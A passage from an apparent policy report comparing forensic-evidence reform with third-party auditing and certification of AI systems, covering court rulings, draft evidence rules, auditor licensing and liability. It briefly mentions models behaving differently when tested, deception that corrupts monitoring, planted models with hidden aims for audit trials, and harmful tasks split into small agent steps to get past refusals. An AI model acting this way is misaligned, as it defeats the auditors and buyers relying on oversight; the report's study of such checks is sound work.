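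Courts elsewhere have disagreed. The Oregon Court of Appeals went further in *State v. Adams* (2025), ruling that prosecutors had not shown that the usual method of firearms comparison was scientifically valid. A federal appeals court had upheld the use of firearms testimony in *United States v. Hunt*, three months before *Abruquah*, and a judge in the District of Columbia admitted it again in 2024. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, cites both decisions to allow the testimony as signs that newer black-box studies are persuading judges to admit it. PCAST's criticism first led to restrictions on firearms examiners, and then to research that has helped prosecutors get some of those restrictions lifted.

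### Reopening old convictions

A ruling about future testimony does not help people already in prison. In William Richards's bite-mark case, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that an expert's change of mind did not make the original testimony "false" under state law. The court overturned Richards's conviction only after the legislature changed that law in 2014.

Texas passed what lawyers call its junk science law in 2013. Prisoners can get a new trial if relevant science was unavailable at the time of their trial, or if new science contradicts what the prosecution relied on. They must also show that they probably would not have been convicted if that science had been presented at trial. A 2015 amendment made clear that the law also covers cases where an expert has since changed their opinion.

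The law helped Steven Chaney, a Dallas man who had served 28 years for murder. A dentist had told his jury there was a one in a million chance that someone other than Chaney had made a bite mark on the victim. In 2018 the state's highest criminal court overturned the conviction and declared Chaney innocent.

Such successes are rare. The Texas Defender Service, which represents prisoners facing execution, counted 74 applications in the law's first decade in *An Unfulfilled Promise* (2024). About a fifth succeeded, mostly with the help of DNA, and none of the successful applicants was under a death sentence. Some of the failed applications may have been weak. But DNA could often have exposed a wrongful conviction without the new law, so the figures suggest judges are still reluctant to act on discredited science alone.

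### Rule 702 and the stalled rule on AI evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 contains the *Daubert* requirements for expert witnesses. Many judges had been leaving those requirements to the jury, treating doubts about an expert's method as a reason to give the testimony less weight. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 requires whoever offers the expert to first show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that this confusion was the reason for the change.

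The official note to the amendment also warns forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective. The committee that drafts the rules had considered banning overstatement, but the Justice Department opposed a ban, arguing that its own uniform language already dealt with the problem. Several states have copied the amendment, but nobody seems to have measured whether judges exclude more forensic testimony because of it.

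Rule 702 governs witnesses, which leaves a gap when a machine produces the conclusion. An expert who relies on an AI system must defend it under that rule. It is less clear what happens when the witness merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program, as in Furman's example. In an abstract that appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

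The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft of a new Rule 707 meant to close this gap, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the draft. Trial lawyers feared that it would catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and others objected to the cost of hiring experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

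The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026:

| | Draft published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, except from simple instruments | Products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
| What the party must prove | Rule 702's requirements | The same requirements, ordinarily through an expert |
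| Warning to the other side | Not required by the rule | Reasonable notice |

The redraft comes close to PCAST's view of validity. Its explanatory note tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. A system that nobody can explain would normally fail, but it could still pass if validation studies showed a low error rate.

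The committee decided not to publish the redraft and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. By then, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Any revised version would need a new round of public comment. The Rule 702 amendment took effect 28 months after publication, so even a Rule 707 published in August 2027 would probably not apply until December 2029.

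## Applying the forensic lessons to AI certification

American judges may not have a rule on AI evidence until 2029, but the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Auditors and lawmakers are therefore designing AI checks now, and they could learn from forensic science which mistakes to avoid, though only where the two fields are alike.

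### What makes AI certificates easier to get right

Evaluators can repeat AI tests quickly. The first Ames study needed 218 examiners to produce about 3,300 answers. An evaluator could send the invoice agent 3,300 emails in an afternoon, keep every response, and retest any surprising one on an identical copy of the agent. Repetition reduces the error that comes from chance, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If a million emails all used the same 20 tricks, the test would measure very precisely how the agent handles those tricks, but not how it handles others.

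Buyers can also find out more than jurors can. A juror has to decide on the evidence the two sides present, whereas a bank can hire its own testers, try the agent on small payments for a month, and insist on a refund clause. The bank's customers have none of these options, but they could bear some of the losses.

A false identification can put someone in prison for decades, while a company can usually stop using a bad AI product. But a forensic error mostly affects one case, while certifying an unsafe product affects everyone who uses it. If 10,000 companies run the same certified agent, a thief who finds wording that tricks it can steal from all of them on the same day.

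Trials also involve someone who wants the evidence to fail, a safeguard that certification lacks. Defence lawyers often challenged forensic experts badly because they lacked money or training, but prisoners had strong reason to keep objecting until DNA testing arrived. In certification, the developer wants to pass, the auditor wants to be hired again, and the buyer may already have chosen the product. A rival company might want to object, but it can't see the evidence.

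### What makes them harder

Brandon Mayfield's fingerprints were the same in 2004 as when police took them in 1985, but an AI product can change within a week. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the system around a model whose weights stay the same. A company may rewrite the model's standing instructions, loosen a filter, give it a new tool, or send some customers' requests to a different model. If the invoice company updates its agent weekly and has it audited yearly, the audited version is current for about one week a year. Most updates probably don't affect safety, but nobody can be sure which ones do without testing them.

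Fingerprints also look the same whoever examines them, whereas some models behave differently in a test.

AI has no equivalent of DNA profiling. Records of stolen payments can expose common failures, and research on model internals may eventually expose others, but neither can currently show that a certificate was wrong about a rare and severe danger. One possible substitute is to keep old versions of certified models. If an evaluator invents a better test in 2028, it could run the test on a model certified in 2026, much as laboratories ran DNA tests on evidence left over from old trials. Somebody would have to store the model and its settings, and the developer would have to allow the test.

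Severe failures may be too rare to learn from. Suppose ten certified models each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. There is a 60% chance that none of them causes one in five years. If each model's risk were only 0.1% a year, the chance would be 95%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the certificates were any good.

These differences mean that error rates from fingerprint or firearm examination do not apply to AI. The forensic record is more useful as a list of ways a check can fail, and each current proposal deals with some of them.

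### Four levels of assurance

An audit that lasts three weeks and one that lasts three years could lead to the same badge. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which depend on how much the auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust:

| Level | Access and time | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on and off, plus a few internal documents; weeks to months | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
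| 2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews; at least several months | Problems in whatever they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Full access to all models, relevant staff and safety-related messages; several years | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
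| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams; continuous | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they hoped level 2 would be possible by mid-year, but considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time.

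The levels address overstatement well. A sample conclusion for level 1 states the length of the evaluation, the kind of access and the one danger tested, and claims only that the auditors found no evidence of that danger. Hair examiners' testimony would have passed the FBI's review if it had been this limited. A badge could still leave out the caveats, and some buyers might assume that "Level 1" is the best.

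Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company. Otherwise a developer could submit its safest product while its staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat can carry out the same task in small steps as an agent.

The main gap is validity, because the levels rank how closely auditors looked and nobody has measured how often auditors at each level are right. Brundage and colleagues write that a level 3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true", which is plausible but untested. Experienced dentists agreed less about bite marks, even though it had also seemed plausible that they would agree more. Better access should help auditors catch a company that is lying, but it will help less when the company is honest and everybody is relying on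 the same poor test.

Researchers could test this at a company willing to take part. They would plant problems, such as an altered log, an undeclared training run and a model with a hidden aim, then send in separate teams with level 1 and level 2 access. If the level 2 teams found no more problems than the level 1 teams, buyers would have little reason to pay extra for a level 2 certificate.

The levels deal with independence mostly at the top, where audits are not yet practical. At level 3, somebody other than the developer must pay for the audit. Level 4 adds separately chosen teams that share no dependencies, and such teams might have caught the FBI's mistake in the Mayfield case. At level 2, auditors face cooling-off periods and must not depend too heavily on one client, but the developer can still pay them. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the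 end of 2026.

They also expect auditors to let companies fix problems before the results come out. This is good for safety, but published audits will then be mostly favourable. A buyer could not tell a company that passed the first time from one that needed five rounds of repairs unless the auditor reported the number of rounds.

### Boards and licences for auditors

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), David Manheim and colleagues argue that publishing fixed audit standards can do harm, because AI changes quickly and inconsistent standards multiply. They propose a permanent board to keep revising the standards. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body Congress created after Enron's collapse to oversee company auditors. It would write auditing standards, subject to government approval, inspect audits, and revoke the credentials of bad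 auditors.

Such a board would have the power that forensic reformers mostly lacked. The National Commission on Forensic Science could only advise, and laboratories can choose whether to follow the standards that replaced much of its work. If the board's inspectors repeated some tests themselves, their work would also resemble the back-checks that worked in Gujarat.

But a board can standardise a bad method. Forensic dentists had a board that certified examiners, and its members still could not agree on which injuries were bites. An AI board dominated by auditors could apply a version of the *Frye* test, in which a method is acceptable because the people who sell it accept it. Requiring a study of a method's false passes before the board adopts it would reduce that risk. Constant revision of methods makes such studies harder, because a method may change before anyone finishes testing it.

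The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is the most detailed American plan for licensing auditors. A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released it as a discussion draft in June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year and have an audit every six months. The director of the Commerce Department's AI-testing centre would issue the licences and could order an extra audit to reproduce an earlier finding.

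The Illinois audits mainly check whether a developer kept to the law and to its own framework. The draft would also have auditors judge whether the framework is good enough, which would stop a developer from passing by promising very little. The draft's test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as weapons or a loss of control. No evaluation can make that comparison with a known error rate. An auditor would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe and weigh it against the benefits, though nobody can measure either, and the lead auditor would sign the result.

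Applicants for a licence would have to describe their benchmarks and methods, and the director would have to find every part of the plan adequate. That review would be a natural point to demand evidence that the methods work, but the draft does not specifically require a study of false passes.

Buyers would learn little from these audits, because the reports would go to the director and to state attorneys general who ask for them, and the draft exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. If the override included the Illinois audits, the public could lose the summaries and redacted reports that Illinois developers will have to publish. The draft's audit rules would also expire after three years, which leaves time for about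 four rounds of audits.

### Incident reports and narrow audits

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose some of the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach on the ground that companies have much of the expertise and that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. It wants the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.)

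Good incident reports would help correct errors faster. If every report recorded which certificate, if any, the system had, a regulator could compare certified and uncertified products, as Edelman did with websites. If certified systems caused more incidents than similar uncertified ones, that would be a strong warning about the certificate. The comparison would work best for common failures, and only if companies noticed and reported them.

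The "trust" half of the approach repeats a problem from forensic science. Crime laboratories also had most of the expertise in their methods, and for decades they saw little need to measure their own errors. Verification helps only if the state can hire people able to challenge a company's evidence, and it may struggle to match the companies' salaries.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor could therefore follow every rule and still test for the wrong danger. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring software,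 which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

CDT's warning applies to the congressional draft, whose billion-dollar threshold focuses auditors on catastrophes, the hardest failures to test for. An agent that stole $20,000 from each of 1,000 small businesses would cause $20 million in losses, far below the threshold.

### Expiry and retesting

A certificate for a product that keeps changing needs an expiry date, or at least a way to withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues propose basing the frequency of each check on how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, look again after each major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the product's behaviour continuously.

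The Obernolte and Trahan draft would give an auditor seven days to report that an earlier finding no longer holds, and the developer another seven days to respond. This would be much faster than the FBI hair review, which in 2015 was still correcting testimony from before 2000. But the auditor's seven days begin only when the auditor decides that the finding no longer holds, and the draft does not require anyone to tell customers, so the buyer's purchase form would still be marked "Safety certified: yes".

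Brundage and colleagues suggest a public website that shows each company's auditor and latest conclusions. Perhaps few buyers would visit it, just as few eBay buyers opened sellers' profiles. Buyers would be more likely to notice that a certificate had lapsed if its badge disappeared from the product's own page.

Frequent retesting could lead issuers to allow retakes, which would let more dangerous systems pass. In the earlier example, the check passed 95% of safe systems. If an issuer ran that check every month and the results were independent, 46% of safe systems would fail at least once a year. Developers would complain, with some justification, and the issuer would probably let them retake the test. But a check that catches 80% of dangerous systems on one attempt catches only 51% if the developer gets three attempts and needs to pass once. Results for the same system are unlikely to be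 fully independent, so the real effects would be smaller. An issuer could limit these effects by following each failure with a larger test that uses new material, and by counting all the results together.

Retesting old versions of a model would require preserving them better. Under the congressional draft, developers and auditors would have to keep audit reports and supporting materials for five years, but the draft does not mention keeping the models themselves.

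### When a certificate gains legal force

So far, a sceptical buyer can simply ignore a certificate. That changes if the law requires a court to give it weight, because a weak check can then decide a case even when everyone involved knows that it is weak. The effect depends on the form of protection:

| Effect of the certificate | What it means for a customer who sues |
|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury may consider the certificate along with everything else |
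| Presumption | The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care, and the customer must prove otherwise |
| Complete defence | The customer loses if the certificate was valid, however weak the check |
| Immunity for the auditor | The customer can sue the developer but not the auditor |

A developer can already offer an audit as evidence of care, which Brundage and colleagues list among the benefits of auditing. But American courts do not have to accept that an industry's usual practice is good enough. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most tugs at the time did not carry them. Courts applying *Frye* did almost the opposite when they admitted forensic methods because practitioners generally accepted them.

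A presumption or complete defence would make gaming more attractive. In the earlier example, cheating saved the invoice company $280,000 and exposure cost it $1 million, so cheating was cheaper on average if the chance of exposure was below 28%. If $600,000 of that million was damages and a certificate removed them, exposure would cost $400,000, and cheating would be cheaper if the chance of exposure was below 70%. A law could withdraw the protection from a company that had gamed its check, but an injured customer would first have to discover this, probably without access to the test records.

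There is a case for giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits. They would have a reason to accept a demanding audit that they could otherwise avoid, and they would know in advance what the law requires. The case is strongest when the audit's rate of false passes is known to be low. If that rate is unknown, the public gives up part of its right to sue in exchange for a benefit that nobody has measured.

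Early versions of SB 813, California's measure on audit standards, would have protected developers in lawsuits over injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. In the European Union, regulators must presume that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements if it follows the official standards that cover them, but this presumption does not settle a claim for damages.

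The independent verification section of Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would protect auditors, but it gives developers no defence or presumption. A licensed auditor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the auditor's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". An auditor that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. If a catastrophe destroyed property but hurt nobody, even a dishonest auditor would be immune, though it could lose its licence.

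The drafters borrowed much of this from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines, and one clause still refers to a "covered countermeasure" given to the victim. An auditor might earn $600,000 for a level 1 audit of a model that could cause $1 billion in damage. Without the immunity, few firms would take that risk, and insurers might refuse to cover it.

Forensic witnesses have similar protection. In *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983), a convicted man sued a police officer who had testified that the man was one of at most 50 to 100 people in Bloomington, Indiana, whose thumbprint could match a partial print. The Supreme Court ruled that police witnesses are immune from civil rights suits over their trial testimony. This immunity protects honest witnesses from angry defendants, but it also removes one of the few penalties for overstating a match. The draft at least requires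 the director to revoke an auditor's licence after finding that models the auditor verified carry unacceptable catastrophic risks. This could deter auditors if the director looked for such cases, although the evidence might arrive too late.

None of this is law. Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the June draft, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it keeps the independent audits and varies the requirements with the size of the developer. It is one of dozens of AI bills that members of both chambers had introduced by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The current Congress ends on 3 January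 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

Some members of Congress now want developers to face more lawsuits. In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties calling for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Greater liability would make developers more eager to get certified as evidence of care, and probably more eager to ask for legal protection in return.

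### Whether a weak certificate is better than none

Buyers may respond to a certificate by dropping their own precautions, so a check that catches some dangerous systems might not be better than no check, though it would be if nothing else changed.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and that each would do the same amount of damage if nobody intervened. Buyers have a person look over the agent's payments, which prevents 75% of the damage. Systems that fail the check never reach the market. The table counts the remaining damage, with one unit for each dangerous system that nobody stops:

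| | Buyers keep their own precautions | Buyers drop them |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 25 | 100 |
| Certificate that catches 80% of dangerous systems | 5 | 20 |
| Certificate that catches 30% | 17.5 | 70 |

If buyers keep their precautions, even the weak certificate reduces the damage from 25 to 17.5. If they drop them because of the certificate, the damage rises to 70. In general, a certificate that replaces other precautions does harm when it stops a smaller share of the damage than they did. (Dropping the precautions also saves money, so a buyer might reasonably accept slightly more damage.)

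There is little evidence on how buyers respond to certification. In the experiment with certified and uncertified systems for spotting bacteria, people were slightly less vigilant about the certified system before they had used it. In the simulated market, labels did not lead people to hand more decisions to AI. Neither experiment involved a company deciding whether to keep paying someone to check its invoices.

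Some campaigners who want to ban superintelligence argue that outside evaluations of frontier models mainly help the companies that build them. They say that evaluations matter only if somebody must act on the results, and that no company has ever had to hold back a model because an outside evaluator found it dangerous. They add that evaluations take money and talent away from the campaign for laws that would force companies to stop.

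Defenders of evaluations reply that Europe, California and New York have already passed AI laws, and that evaluators helped to make some of them possible. A legislature can more easily require audits if people already know how to do them. American drug law also developed in stages, and manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. This is a good answer to the claim that evaluations prevent regulation, but a weaker one to the complaint about consequences, because the new state laws mostly require companies to disclose or report information and do not require them to pass an outside test before a release.

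The campaigners also object that evaluations reverse the burden of proof by letting a company go ahead until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous. They think the company should first have to show that the model is safe. PCAST similarly put the burden on whoever wanted to use a forensic method. But tests cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a frontier model can do, so a strict version of this rule would stop frontier development. The campaigners would welcome that, but many evaluators consider it politically unachievable and prefer to build checks that could be tightened later. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what governments can be persuaded to do, which studying certificates will not resolve.

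Passing a certification check can shift the burden of proof further onto regulators. Regulators who want to restrict a certified model have to explain why the certificate is wrong, even if the check could never have detected the danger they are worried about. This is probably the best reason for people who fear catastrophe to be suspicious of certificates.

The remaining complaint is that evaluators depend on developers for access and often come from the same companies and social circles. Defenders answer that few people have the necessary expertise, so some movement between developers and evaluators is unavoidable. The problem varies between organisations. In a comment under *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official ties with developers would inconvenience the organisation but not threaten its existence.

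It also matters what outside assessors have agreed to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between assessors who use a different method to test a developer's safety conclusions and those who add expertise or staff to the developer's own testing. Both are useful, but only the first group checks the developer's claims. The phrase "third-party testing" in a press release could refer to either.

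An audit can also make products safer even if it is not good at predicting which ones are dangerous. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. They also expect companies to invest in safeguards earlier if they know outsiders will check them, and auditors to spread good practices between companies. The Gujarat experiment supports this general idea, because pollution fell at plants that could no longer choose their auditors. These examples do not show how many serious problems the tests missed, but someone who only wants companies to behave better may not need to know that.

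How a test affects the company's conduct depends on what the company can predict. If the invoice company knows only that the auditor will write new attacks, making the agent safer is the surest way to prepare. A bad result must also have consequences for the company, as it did in Gujarat. And the test must be somehow related to the danger, or the company will spend its money fixing the wrong thing.

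Wide participation in audits also matters. Brundage and colleagues warn that if audits are optional, careless developers will save money by skipping the audits that careful developers pay for. Compulsory audits avoid that problem, but they could also give nearly every product the same certificate.

An issuer that mainly wants to improve conduct could publish its auditors' findings without declaring anything safe. For example, it could report that auditors visited the company in March, found four faults, and confirmed in April that the company had fixed three of them. The notice would still put pressure on the company to fix the fourth, and it would give a buyer more reason to keep checking the invoices than a declaration of safety would.
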